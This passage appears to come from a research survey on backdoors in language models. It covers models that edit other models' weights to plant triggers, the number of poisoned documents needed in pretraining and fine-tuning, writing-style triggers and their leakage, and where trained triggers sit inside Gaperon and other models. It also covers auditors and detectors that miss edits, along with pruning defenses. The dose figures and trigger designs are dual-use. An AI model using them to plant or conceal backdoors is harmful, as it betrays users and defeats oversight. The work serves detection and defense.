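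*Autonomous Parameter Surgery* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) did test near-misses. A language model edited the weights of three smaller models, with 0.8 to 3 billion parameters, so that a marker in the right place would turn positive reviews into negative ones. Over 18 sessions, the success rate averaged 99.2% and the cost averaged $1.74 per session. But the first attempts also raised the error rate on near-misses, such as the marker in a different place, by 25 to 55 percentage points. Repeated testing and correction reduced the average increase to between 3.5 and 3.8 points. On a different kind of review, the largest increase in a single session was 17 points. Making the trigger precise therefore seems to take more work than making it reliable.

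Only one of the 18 sessions ended with an edit to a single neuron, which changed 6,144 weights. The others spread the change over many more neurons. In *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, Wang, Lu and Li (2026) asked five language models to edit three networks without running them or seeing any task data. They found that smaller edits don't necessarily reduce accuracy less. In a small digit classifier, GPT-6 Astra succeeded by changing only six weights, with no measurable loss of accuracy. In the image classifier ResNet-18, the successful edit that changed the fewest weights, 29,769, cut accuracy from 92.0% to 69.5%, while another edit changed 83,407 weights and left accuracy at 90.5%.

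The study's half-billion-parameter language model was harder to edit successfully. GPT-6 Astra changed 0.02% of the model's weights and achieved a 100% success rate on news classification, but the other four editors' success rates stayed below 4%. Wang and colleagues did not record every attempt, so their results show what an editor can do but not how often it succeeds.

### Traces in the weights

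An edited neuron has to override the model's original prediction of another token, which tends to leave unusual weights. Zeng and colleagues prove that if an edit uses one neuron per payload token and must change the stream by a certain amount at every payload position, each edited neuron's weights must exceed a minimum size. Subtracting the original weights would make the edit obvious, since only a few neurons will have changed.

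Zeng and colleagues tested whether an auditor could detect edits without access to the original model. They gave two AI auditors 114 edited models and 103 unedited ones, one at a time. The auditors could read the weights and run the model for up to two hours, but they did not know the trigger, the payload or the location of any edit.

| Auditor | Models | Judged edited (%) | Judged clean (%) | No decision (%) |
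|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Edited | 72.8 | 0 | 27.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Unedited | 1.0 | 0 | 99.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Edited | 56.1 | 41.2 | 2.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Unedited | 1.9 | 93.2 | 4.9 |

Both auditors rarely raised false alarms, so when one flags a model, that is some evidence that the model was edited. Their other answers are less useful, because GPT-6 Astra never declared any model clean and Claude Opus 5.5 declared 47 of the edited models clean. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026), which announced the study on 10 November, calls the threat "detectable by frontier agents". That is true of most of these edits, but a clean verdict from such an audit is weak evidence that a model is safe.

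In an earlier trial, Claude Opus 5 found all seven edited neurons in a Nemotron model and recovered the payload, but its instructions happened to name one of them as an example. In another session with the same instructions, it mistook a normal pattern of activity in the unedited model for tampering.

Zeng and colleagues also built a detector that combines five measurements of the weights in the last feed-forward block. Three measure features that the attack's design should produce, and the other two came from an AI model's suggestions. The detector caught 91.4% of the edited models in its test set and wrongly flagged 9.7% of the clean ones. The three design-based measurements alone caught 80.0% with the same false-alarm rate, while the other two alone caught 91.4% but wrongly flagged 32.3% of clean models.

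The detector caught 32 of 35 edited models and wrongly flagged 3 of 31 clean ones. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 26%. Even the observed rate of 9.7% would be a serious problem for a site that hosts many models. If one model in a thousand had such a backdoor, only about 1% of the detector's alarms would be correct.

The edited models in the test set were also very similar to those used to train the detector, since all of them were versions of the same three base models, edited by the same method with different settings. The high detection rate may therefore not carry over to another base model, or to edits like most of those in *Autonomous Parameter Surgery*, which changed many weights slightly instead of rewriting a few neurons.

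## Experiments that teach a hidden behaviour through training data

An attacker who can only add documents to a training set can't choose which weights hold the backdoor, and training on ordinary documents keeps changing those weights. It isn't obvious that a few planted examples could have a lasting effect on a model trained on hundreds of billions of tokens.

### Learning a rule and its exception

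*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a small language model that learns to answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" correctly, even when the user suggests a wrong answer. In some training examples, a short phrase comes before the question, and the answer agrees with whatever the user suggested. When the backdoor works, the model accepts nearly every wrong suggestion that follows the phrase, while its accuracy on questions without the phrase stays at about 88%.

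The model has to learn to agree after the phrase and to keep correcting the user the rest of the time. If every training example agreed with the user, the model would learn to agree all the time. *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives the training loss as (1 − α) × (error on clean examples) + α × (error on poisoned examples), where α is the weight on the poisoned examples. A model that ignores the trigger can't make both errors small, because the two kinds of example call for different answers to similar questions.

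Some experimenters use pairs of prompts that differ only in the trigger. For one backdoor in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), the training data contains every instruction twice, once with a normal answer and once with the trigger added and a hostile phrase repeated many times as the answer. In pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, the ordinary documents already teach the normal behaviour.

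### How many documents pretraining takes

Earlier work on poisoned pretraining assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%, which is an impractical amount of text for a large model. Souly and colleagues tested whether the percentage matters. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice as much data, so the datasets ranged from 6 to 260 billion tokens. Each dataset contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. They trained each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

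Souly and colleagues trained models to produce gibberish after the trigger. They measured this by perplexity, which is higher the less predictable a text is, and counted an increase of more than 50 after the trigger as a success. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the increase was above 200 at every model size by the end of training, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest, which was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text.

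Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution. The linear classifier with one free weight suggests another reason. Training changes a weight in proportion to the input it multiplies, so examples with x₂ = 0 don't change the second weight, however many there are. Documents without the trigger may likewise have little effect on the weights that respond to it. This can be only roughly true of a deep network, since further clean training does weaken backdoors.

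A second set of experiments used a different payload, a switch from English to German. Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia-6.9B, an open model, from halfway through its original training and varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on. Packing many of them into the same batch (the group of examples used for one weight update) made each one less effective. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model needs a certain number of successive updates to learn the behaviour.

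The figure of 250 doesn't apply in every setting. When Pythia was trained on batches that contained only poison, the attack became strong after about four batches, or roughly 4,000 examples. The payload, model and packing all differed from the gibberish experiment, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed to the difference.

### Fine-tuning

The same pattern appeared when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed. They fitted the attack success rate with the formula 0.86 × n^(−q), where q = 0.86^k, n is the size of the dataset and k is the number of poisoned examples. By this formula, a 50% success rate takes about 17 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 20 in a dataset of 100,000.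 They warn that other formulas might fit the data equally well.

GPT-3.5-turbo, fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service, needed 50 to 90 poisoned examples to reply in German more than 80% of the time after the trigger, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The learning rate, which controls the size of each update, mattered more than the size of the dataset. With a dataset of 1,000 examples, reducing the learning rate sixteenfold raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90. An attacker who only supplies data doesn't set the learning rate, so they can't be sure how many poisoned examples will be enough.

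### Payloads that need no new skill

Souly and colleagues tested three payloads: gibberish, German and compliance with harmful requests. None requires the model to learn much. Producing gibberish takes no skill, and a model that has read German can already write some. Lasnier and colleagues found that the Gaperon triggers, too, work largely through components the models already use to handle language. An attacker who wanted an agent to carry out a particular series of actions in a particular situation would have to teach it much more. Souly and colleagues leave open whether such payloads need more data.

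Training can produce more flexible payloads than the fixed sequences that Zeng and colleagues wrote into neurons. A second backdoor in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* makes the model answer the question as usual but include a fact or comparison about whales. The model learned this from another model's answers, without seeing the instructions that told the other model to mention whales. A fifth of its training prompts contained the trigger, so the result shows that the behaviour can be learned but not how few examples would be enough.

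### Gaperon and Apertus

Souly and colleagues' largest training run used 260 billion tokens, but developers now commonly train on trillions. Two families of public models contain language-switching triggers introduced during training at that scale, and they gave opposite results.

Godey and colleagues gave the Gaperon models 25,600 documents for each trigger, spread throughout pretraining. The switch to German worked in 89.6%, 98.3% and 99.0% of tests on the small, middle and large models. These rates were at most 1.6 percentage points below those for the switch to French, even though German made up less than 1% of the training data, according to *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026).

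*Apertus* (2025) describes two multilingual models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Their developers planted a trigger for German using 50 conversations, each included twice, in which a user asks a question in English, adds a special string of characters and gets a reply in German. They deliberately used very few examples, to avoid side effects and to make the behaviour easy to overwrite. When Antoun and colleagues tested the released models, the trigger did not work reliably.

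| Experiment | Parameters | Training tokens | Triggered examples seen | Payload | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, lowest dose | 0.6 to 13 billion | 6 to 260 billion | 100 | Gibberish | Failed |
| Souly and colleagues, middle dose | 0.6 to 13 billion | 6 to 260 billion | 250 | Gibberish | Worked at every size |
| Gaperon | 1.5, 8 and 24 billion | 2 to 4 trillion | 25,600 per trigger | French or German | 89.6% to 99.3% success |
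| Apertus | 8 and 70 billion | More than 13 trillion | 100 (50 seen twice) | German | No reliable triggering |

The Apertus result is expected given the number of examples, since 100 documents were too few even for the models Souly and colleagues trained. Antoun and colleagues also consider the small number a plausible explanation, but they describe their tests as preliminary and give no success rates. The Apertus developers planted the trigger only in pretraining, partly to find out whether it would survive the later stages, so the models may instead have learned the behaviour and then lost it.

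Gaperon tested only one number of examples, about 100 times what was enough to teach gibberish, so it doesn't show how many a model of this kind needs. To test the claim that this number is nearly constant, a run on trillions of tokens with a few hundred or a few thousand triggered documents would be much better than either family.

Percentages of poisoned data are a poor way to compare these experiments because the papers count poison differently. Godey and colleagues count only the trigger tokens, which for their largest model come to about one million out of 2 trillion, or 20 per poisoned document. Souly and colleagues count every token in a poisoned document, an average of 1,680.

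### Writing style as a trigger

Qi, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Style of Text!*, used the style of a whole sentence as the trigger. They rewrote some training examples in a style such as that of the Bible, Shakespeare or song lyrics, and gave them the attacker's label. They then trained small text classifiers that classified film reviews by sentiment, detected hate speech or sorted news by topic. The attack success rate was above 90% in almost all cases. When no defence was in place, it was slightly lower than for triggers made of inserted words or sentences.

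Some of this success may not come from the backdoor. Qi and colleagues also attacked classifiers that had no backdoor, restyling each film review until the classifier got a version wrong. This worked for 91% to 96% of the reviews. The backdoor test was stricter, since it allowed only one style, but unusual style alone clearly confuses such models. *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks* (2022) points out that restyling can also change what a sentence means, in which case the attacker's label may be the right one.

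Wei and colleagues applied the idea to current language models and used an AI model to rewrite the text. Their payload was a fixed sentence that pointed the reader to a website, added to an otherwise normal answer. They trained LoRA adapters for four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using 500 general instructions and a poisoning rate of 20%.

With ordinary training on the poisoned data, the six styles worked on 58.0% to 92.0% of triggered prompts in Mistral, but on only 1.5% to 50.5% in Llama-3.1. A fixed trigger word reached 98.5% in the same Llama model, so the model could learn the payload but had difficulty recognizing the style. Wei and colleagues then changed the training objective to put more weight on the payload, which otherwise contributes little to the error on a long answer. This raised the range for Llama to 63.0% to 96.0%. These higher figures apply to an attacker who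 runs the training, because someone who can only contribute data can't change the objective. Qi and colleagues had also changed the objective.

Even those figures may be optimistic. In a separate test, Wei and colleagues repeated each fine-tuning run ten times. Llama's average success rate was 68.4% for the biblical style and 49.3% for the informal one, compared with 96.0% and 90.5% in the main results.

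### Styles that ordinary users also write in

Wei and colleagues also tested the models on customer-support tickets, which were not used in training. The table gives the lowest and highest results among the four models with the changed objective. Each result comes from 200 test cases.

| Trigger | Success on tickets (%) | Leakage on general instructions (%) | Leakage on tickets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
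| Biblical style | 97.0 to 100 | 0 to 1.0 | 1.0 to 2.5 |
| Shakespearean style | 94.0 to 98.5 | 0 to 7.5 | 0.5 to 3.5 |
| Poetic style | 93.5 to 100 | 0.5 to 2.0 | 3.0 to 17.0 |
| Informal style | 81.5 to 92.0 | 0.5 to 5.0 | 2.0 to 9.5 |
| Step-by-step style | 86.5 to 100 | 0 to 6.5 | 2.5 to 36.5 |
| Legal style | 88.0 to 97.5 | 0.5 to 13.0 | 11.0 to 73.5 |
| Plain rewording by GPT-3.5 | 54.5 to 98.5 | 1.0 to 11.5 | 15.0 to 97.5 |
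| Fixed word | 86.5 to 100 | 0.5 to 3.5 | 1.0 to 6.5 |
| Fixed sentence | 89.5 to 99.5 | 0 to 19.5 | 0 to 36.5 |

The success rates are mostly high, but leakage depends heavily on the style. The legal style set off the payload in 73.5% of ordinary tickets in one model, probably because many customers write formally or list their problem step by step, whereas few write like the Bible or Shakespeare. Plain rewording by GPT-3.5, the least distinctive style, leaked in up to 97.5% of tickets, so often that the backdoor is hardly hidden.

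An attacker therefore faces a trade-off, which *Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries* (2023) describes for text classifiers, where more distinct styles may work better as triggers but are also easier to spot. Wei and colleagues found that their step-by-step text had an average perplexity of 10.75, compared with 19.12 for the original instructions, so it would pass a filter for odd text. However, it also resembles what honest users write.

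Leakage also depends on the type of prompt. The model with 73.5% leakage on tickets leaked the legal style on only 13.0% of general instructions. An attacker who doesn't know who will use the model can't fully test for leakage in advance.

Distinctness is only part of the explanation. The fixed sentence, a remark about having watched a film, would be very strange in a support ticket, yet Llama produced its payload for 36.5% of ordinary tickets. The model had evidently learned a broader trigger than the one in its training data.

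### A manner of writing as the payload

A backdoor's payload can also be a style. Some of the eight backdoors in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) change the sentiment or letter case of the model's text. The habit of agreeing with a user's wrong answer is a similar payload, since it affects how the model responds to any question and has no fixed wording.

Language switching is the clearest case for measuring spillover because software can reliably identify a text's language. Souly and colleagues found that poisoning Pythia left its clean accuracy unchanged, so the model did not start writing German without a trigger. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* likewise reports no mention of whales without the trigger.

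These payloads are easy to recognize. It would be harder to show that a subtle payload, such as a slightly warmer tone, appears only with its trigger, because some ordinary answers would have that tone anyway. An experimenter would have to compare many untriggered answers with those of a clean model to find out whether the tone had spread. The same difficulty applies to hidden changes of style that have no trigger, including traits a model picks up from apparently unrelated data.

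### Near-misses and damage to other behaviour

Souly and colleagues also measured near-trigger accuracy, the share of prompts with a similar but wrong trigger phrase on which the model behaves normally. In Pythia, training on fully poisoned batches lowered this measure somewhat, even though clean accuracy did not change. Near-trigger accuracy recovered quickly during further training on clean text, while the backdoor faded slowly. Poisoning early in pretraining could therefore leave a more precise trigger than poisoning at the end.

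One Llama model, fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger and none that didn't. It also complied about 7% of the time when a request contained a phrase similar to the trigger (a near-trigger accuracy of 93%). A safety tester who happened to try such phrases might notice the hidden behaviour.

Combining several words in a trigger makes accidental activation less likely. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) tested triggers of one to five words in three models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. One-word triggers activated the backdoor on 0.8% to 1.2% of 5,000 ordinary queries, two-word triggers on 0.2% to 0.3%, and five-word triggers on 0.1%. The backdoor's success rate was above 94% in every configuration and rose with longer combinations. Even at 0.1%, a million queries would produce about a thousand false activations,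 which matters if the payload is conspicuous.

Damage to general ability is harder to attribute to the poison. The poisoned Pythia model scored within one percentage point of the original on eight benchmarks. The Llama model fine-tuned on poisoned data did much worse than the original, but so did a version that Souly and colleagues fine-tuned without poison. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the original scored 95%, the poisoned version 75% and the version fine-tuned without poison 50%. The fine-tuned models scored lower partly because they had trouble answering with just a letter.

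The models also became overcautious. On questions that sound harmful but aren't, the original model refused 6% of the time, the version without poison 29% and the poisoned version 39%. With 100 questions per model, the difference between the last two could be chance. Most of the increase also appeared in the version without poison, so comparing the poisoned version only with the original would have wrongly suggested that the backdoor caused it.

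## Where trained backdoors sit inside language models

Training a backdoor into a language model might create a separate subnetwork for the hidden behaviour, much as an attacker would by writing neurons by hand, or it might reuse components that already serve ordinary tasks. The most detailed evidence comes from three studies of the Gaperon models and their language-switching triggers.

### Activation patching, step by step

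Activation patching replaces one component's activity with its activity on another input, to test whether that component causes a behaviour. Kulumba and colleagues applied it to the French trigger in Gaperon-8B, running the model three times on each passage:

1. In the clean run, the model reads an English passage followed by the trigger, and the experimenters save the activity of each component. ("Clean" means only that the input is undamaged.)
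2. In the corrupt run, random noise replaces the trigger's tokens, and the model no longer favours French.
3. The patched run repeats the corrupt run, except that one component gets its saved activity from the clean run.

If the output moves back towards French, the component carries information about the trigger. To measure this, Kulumba and colleagues took the average score of a set of French tokens as the next token and subtracted the average score of a set of English ones. Call the difference d. The component's recovery is then

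(d in the patched run − d in the corrupt run) / (d in the clean run − d in the corrupt run) × 100%.

The median d was about 5.5 with the trigger and −0.9 with noise in its place. A component that raised d from −0.9 to 3.1 would therefore have a recovery of 4.0/6.4, or about 63%.

The reverse experiment, a form of ablation, puts a component's corrupt activity into the clean run. It tests whether the behaviour depends on the component, while patching tests whether the component can restore the behaviour. The results can differ if several components carry the same information. Each may restore some French, yet the model may still produce French without any one of them.

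### Heads that the trigger shares with ordinary language

Lasnier and colleagues used patching to compare the attention heads that respond to a trigger with those that normally handle the output language. They studied all three Gaperon models, using 1,000 English passages published after the models' training data ended. In the corrupt run they used fake triggers, which were Latin phrases with the same number of tokens in each word as the real trigger, so that the presence of Latin could not explain a difference. They picked the ten heads that did most to raise the probability of the right first token in a French or German continuation. To find the ordinary language heads, they left out the trigger and compared passages written in the target language with the same passages in English.

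The Jaccard index measures the overlap between two sets by dividing the number of items in both by the number in at least one. Two sets of ten heads that share five contain 15 different heads in total, so their index is 5/15, or 0.33. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the index was 0.33 for French and 0.43, or six shared heads, for German. Across all three models, it ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, or three to six shared heads. Two random sets of ten from the 8-billion-parameter model's 1,024 heads would share only about 0.1 heads on average, giving an expected index below 0.01.

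The overlap could easily exceed chance, though, because both searches looked for heads that make a word of the target language more likely. Any head that helps produce French late in the network could turn up in both, however the model had recognized the trigger. The overlap is therefore good evidence that the trigger has no separate mechanism for writing French, but much weaker evidence about the earlier steps.

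Two other findings support reuse. The models depended on many of the same heads for Italian and Spanish, which have no trigger, so these heads are not a by-product of the backdoor. Lasnier and colleagues also compared the average output of the most strongly shared head after a trigger with its output after ordinary text in the same language. The cosine similarity (1 for outputs pointing in the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones) was between 0.37 and 0.80 in five of the six combinations of model and language, but only 0.13 for French in the smallest model.

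The ablation results are stronger evidence for German than for French that the trigger depends on the shared heads. Lasnier and colleagues disabled these heads and measured how much worse the model became at predicting the continuation, compared with disabling random heads. Predictions of German got worse in all three models, but predictions of French hardly changed in the two larger ones. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that the models were trained on so much French that they have other ways of producing it, which is plausible but untested. The measure may also hide an effect on the switch to French itself, because it covers the whole continuation, and after a few French words the model can predict more French from the context alone.

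### The path from trigger to French

Kulumba and colleagues followed the French trigger through Gaperon-8B from input to output and divided its path into three stages.

In layers 3 to 7 (counting from 0 to 31), attention heads move information from the trigger's nine tokens to the last position. Many heads contribute to this. No single head had a recovery above about 3%, and the ten strongest together reached 20% to 25%. The heads seem to assemble each of the trigger's three Latin words from its tokens and then add the words together. Since a sum doesn't depend on order, this would explain why most rearrangements of the words still work but shuffling their tokens usually doesn't.

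The signal then stays at the last position through the middle layers, where no feed-forward block adds to it. The feed-forward block in the last layer turns it into higher scores for French words. Recovery was about 62% for this block alone and about 22% for attention in layer 17. The layer 17 figure varied widely between prompts, and further experiments did not establish what that layer does.

Corrupting the last position at any single layer stopped the switch. Kulumba and colleagues call this a serial bottleneck, meaning that the signal has no parallel route through other positions. Part of this result is expected, because a transformer predicts the next word from the last position, and in this test that position also held the trigger's last token. The result is more informative about the middle layers, where later heads could in principle have attended to the trigger again and rebuilt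 the signal. Blocking attention to the trigger's tokens only in the late layers had no effect, but the signal weakened as Kulumba and colleagues extended the block back to layer 17. The model may therefore read the trigger a second time around that layer, which the three-stage account leaves out.

The results also depend on how the trigger is corrupted. Random noise made the model produce garbled text in six of ten test cases, so Kulumba and colleagues repeated the main measurements with common English words in place of the trigger. The two methods agreed within about three percentage points for the last feed-forward block and for the last position at layers 7, 15 and 31. At layer 3, however, restoring the last position gave 1% recovery with noise and 47% with common words. The evidence is therefore stronger for the late part of the path than for the exact layers in which the model assembles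 the trigger.

Kulumba and colleagues trained a language probe for each layer on 30 pairs of sentences. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, in this case to tell French from English. The probes recognized ordinary French text at every layer. After the trigger, they classified the activity in layers 17 to 26 as English, and classified it as French only at the very end. Yet corrupting the last position in those same layers stopped the model from switching to French.

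Kulumba and colleagues conclude that the signal travels in a direction orthogonal (at right angles) to the one that normally separates French from English. This goes further than the evidence, as they partly acknowledge, because they found a stable French-English direction only in layers 0 to 5. The middle layers therefore have no clear axis for the signal to be orthogonal to. A simpler explanation is also possible. The probes were trained on sentences entirely in French or entirely in English, so they may register the language of the text so far, which is still English just after the trigger, rather than the language the model is about to write. An English passage followed by an ordinary request for French would be a good control, but the probe experiment did not include one. The experiment does show that a probe of this kind can miss a signal that decides the output.

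### How both findings can be true

The reused heads and the signal that probes miss are compatible findings because they mostly concern different parts of the network. The model needs a specific mechanism to recognize the three Latin words, which ordinary English text doesn't call for, but it doesn't need one to write French. It can therefore detect the trigger separately and still produce the French with the components it would use for any French text. Kulumba and colleagues found that the last block handles the trigger's signal and the ordinary French signal alike, and the heads that Lasnier and colleagues found in both sets for French were in layers 27 and 30 of 32.

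Layer 17 appears in both studies' findings. Lasnier and colleagues list a head there among those that respond to both the French and the German trigger, and Kulumba and colleagues could not explain the layer's role. The studies agree less on the late heads, since Kulumba and colleagues found no notable contribution from attention in layers 27 and 30. Those heads may rank high compared with other heads but account for little of the total effect, and a Jaccard index doesn't measure the size of an effect.

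This can be called a subnetwork only in the sense that analysts found it afterwards. It consists of small contributions from many early heads, a signal at one position, and a final block that the model needs for all its other predictions. It can't simply be cut out at the bottleneck, because corrupting the last position stopped the trigger but sometimes also reduced the output to nonsense.

### Features that detect and features that control

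Antoun and colleagues looked for a smaller part of the model to remove. They trained sparse autoencoders on the 1- and 8-billion-parameter Gaperon models and searched for individual features that respond to a trigger. For comparison, they used ordinary training documents and prompts that openly ask for a translation, because a feature that also responds to those may have more to do with French than with the backdoor. They scored each feature by F1, which combines the share of triggered prompts that activate it with the share of its activations that come from triggered prompts, and equals 1 for a perfect detector.

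They then tested whether the features control the behaviour. They ablated up to ten of the best detectors by setting them to zero, and counted how many of 100 triggered prompts still switched language. They tested steering by adding a feature's direction to the model's activity on 100 prompts without the trigger, and counted how many switched anyway. The table gives the best results in layer 15 of the larger model, from autoencoders whose training data contained extra triggered examples.

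| Trigger | Activity analyzed | Best F1 | Prompts switched by steering (%) | Fall in switching after ablation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | Attention | 1.00 | 2 | 2 |
| French | Feed-forward block | 1.00 | 2 | 2 |
| French | Residual stream | 1.00 | 89 | 79 |
| German | Attention | 1.00 | 0 | 1 |
| German | Feed-forward block | 1.00 | 0 | 4 |
| German | Residual stream | 1.00 | 0 | 92 |

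All six searches found a feature that detected the trigger almost perfectly, but only features of the residual stream had much influence on the output. With those features removed, the model switched to French on 3% of triggered prompts instead of 82%, and to German on none instead of 92%. This is probably because one layer's attention or feed-forward block adds only a little to the stream, where earlier layers have already recorded the trigger. The block's activity can therefore reveal the trigger perfectly even though the rest of the network can switch languages without it.

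The French result depends heavily on the autoencoder. Antoun and colleagues trained four autoencoders on the residual stream at this layer. Two stopped the switch to French even with no feature removed, because they reconstructed the model's activity too poorly. A third produced the figures in the table. With the fourth, ablation still lowered the rate by 61 points, but steering worked on only 4% of prompts.

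A high F1 can also be misleading about what a feature detects. In the autoencoder used for the French figures, the same feature was the best detector of both triggers. The comparison texts did not include the other trigger, so a feature that responds to either Latin phrase could score almost perfectly for both. The larger model had shared detectors in 13 of the 27 layers that allowed a comparison, while the smaller model had them in none of its 10.

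Features near the output can reflect a decision the model has already made rather than cause it. This is probably true of three features in the last layer. A gradient-based estimate ranked them among the strongest influences on the French score, but steering them switched at most 3% of prompts, and removing all three raised the rate of French from 71% to 77%.

German was easy to suppress but almost impossible to induce with these features. Antoun and colleagues attribute this to the small amount of German in the training data, but that can't be the whole explanation. In another of their experiments, a single feature from autoencoders trained without triggers switched the model to German on 93% of ordinary prompts. One direction in the model's residual stream is evidently enough to induce German, and the autoencoders trained with triggers may not have isolated it.

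### Attention heads and neurons in other backdoored models

Most studies of other models examine backdoors added by fine-tuning, and several found the behaviour concentrated in far fewer places. In *SafeSeek*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B with LoRA on 1,000 examples, a tenth of them poisoned. The backdoors made the models refuse harmless requests, comply with harmful ones or mislabel news articles. Yu and colleagues then gave every neuron an on-off switch and used the known trigger to train the switches to remove the backdoor while turning off as few neurons as possible.

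Yu and colleagues weakened the backdoors by turning off 0.08% to 0.42% of neurons. For the refusal backdoor in Llama, the attack success rate fell from 100% to 0% on the data used to search for these neurons and to 0.4% on other data. The mislabelling backdoor in the same model, which was triggered by a poetic style, was harder to remove and still worked on 30.1% of examples from a different news source. Scores on three general benchmarks fell by at most 3.3 points. When the researchers could turn off only whole attention heads, they had to turn off 3.6% of them to reduce the refusal backdoor's success rate to 6.6%.

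They conclude that backdoors occupy specialized circuits separate from the model's general abilities, but their own figures for the refusal backdoor suggest that the separation is only partial. To reproduce the backdoor without the rest of the model, they had to keep about 1.7% of neurons in Llama and 6.8% in Qwen, many times more than they had to remove to stop it. Nearly all of these neurons also appear to be in the cleaned model, which works normally. Removing a few neurons can disable a backdoor that shares most of its neurons with the rest of the model, just as corrupting one position disables the trigger in Gaperon.

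Work on attention heads suggests something similar. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) reports that disabling a single head in certain critical layers lowered attack success by 38.2% to 60.2%, depending on the trigger. In Gaperon, by contrast, no early head had a recovery above 3%, but recovery measures how much a single head can restore, while the *Backdoor Collapse* figures measure what the model loses without a head.

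*Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (Lyu, 2025) reports that in backdoored versions of BERT, an older text model, some attention heads that normally attend to a meaningful word such as "brilliant" attended to the trigger word instead. Disabling such heads made the model more accurate on triggered text. *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that triggers also make the attention patterns of different heads in Llama2 more alike. Across three kinds of backdoor, the 99th percentile of similarity between pairs of heads was 0.89 to 0.93 on ordinary inputs and 0.97 to 0.995 on triggered ones. Both ranges come from backdoored models, so some of the difference could be due to the unusual wording of the triggered inputs.

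Jin and colleagues also trained the suspicious heads to attend more like the others. For one backdoor in a Llama2 sentiment classifier, this reduced attack success from 88.7% to 23.4%, but accuracy on clean inputs fell from 86.9% to 80.2%. Further training on clean examples restored most of the lost accuracy. The initial loss suggests that the suspicious heads also contributed to classifying clean inputs.

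In an older study, *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, Lamparth and Reuel (2023) trained a version of GPT-2 with 355 million parameters to write abusive text after a three-word phrase. This backdoor seemed to depend mainly on a different component, the early feed-forward blocks. Replacing the output of a single early block with its average reduced the backdoor's score from 0.29 to between 0.13 and 0.19 in the layers that mattered most, while most attention layers made little difference. The backdoor was weak to begin with, so it may not be typical. Its location also wasn't fixed, because keeping one feed-forward block unchanged during the poisoned training reduced the score to between 0.12 and 0.14, and a block in the middle or near the end of the network worked as well as an early one.

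### How far a language switch generalizes

A language switch is an easy case for reuse, because Gaperon could already write French.

Some harmful payloads may work in the same way. A model that refuses to give dangerous instructions often still has the knowledge to write them, so a backdoor only has to bypass the refusal. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) supports this idea. In its backdoored models, adding the trigger to a harmful request made the model's internal activity resemble its activity on harmless requests. Words other than the original trigger also worked, much as rearranged triggers do in Gaperon.

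The particular layers and percentages are unlikely to generalise. Even within Gaperon-8B, Kulumba and colleagues could not trace the German trigger, because their measurements for it were too noisy. The three Gaperon studies also share most of their authors, their models and their two triggers, so they do not independently confirm one another. A route through a single position suits a switch that the model makes entirely at the next word. Antoun and colleagues expect that backdoors involving tool use or more diffuse aims may pass through other positions. Jin and colleagues' results are weak evidence of such a difference. Their defence usually left more of the backdoor intact when the payload changed the sentiment of a whole answer than when it was a refusal. They attribute this to sentiment's more diffuse effect on attention.

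The distinction between detecting and controlling features should hold more widely, because it doesn't depend on the payload. In any network, a component can detect a trigger without later components using that signal.

Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors reuse existing circuits or need dedicated ones. A backdoor seems most likely to use a separate subnetwork when the model has to learn the payload from scratch, because training would have no suitable circuit to reuse, but none of these studies tested such a payload.

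## Passing on hidden traits through unrelated data

In subliminal learning, a model with some trait (the teacher) writes text unrelated to the trait, and a second model (the student) acquires the trait by training on that text. A careful reader could in principle spot the examples used to train most backdoors into a model, because they contain both the trigger and the payload, but the data in subliminal learning contains no such examples.

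Cloud, Le and colleagues described the effect in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). In their main experiment, a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) told the teacher that it loved owls. The teacher then continued lists of random numbers. The researchers discarded answers in the wrong format and fine-tuned the student, a copy of the original model, on the rest, without the system prompt. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named owls more often than before. Code and written-out reasoning could also carry traits. The effect was strong and consistent in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but inconsistent in open ones. In Qwen2.5-7B, which they trained with LoRA adapters of rank (width) 8, only preferences for cats, penguins, pandas and phoenixes were passed on.

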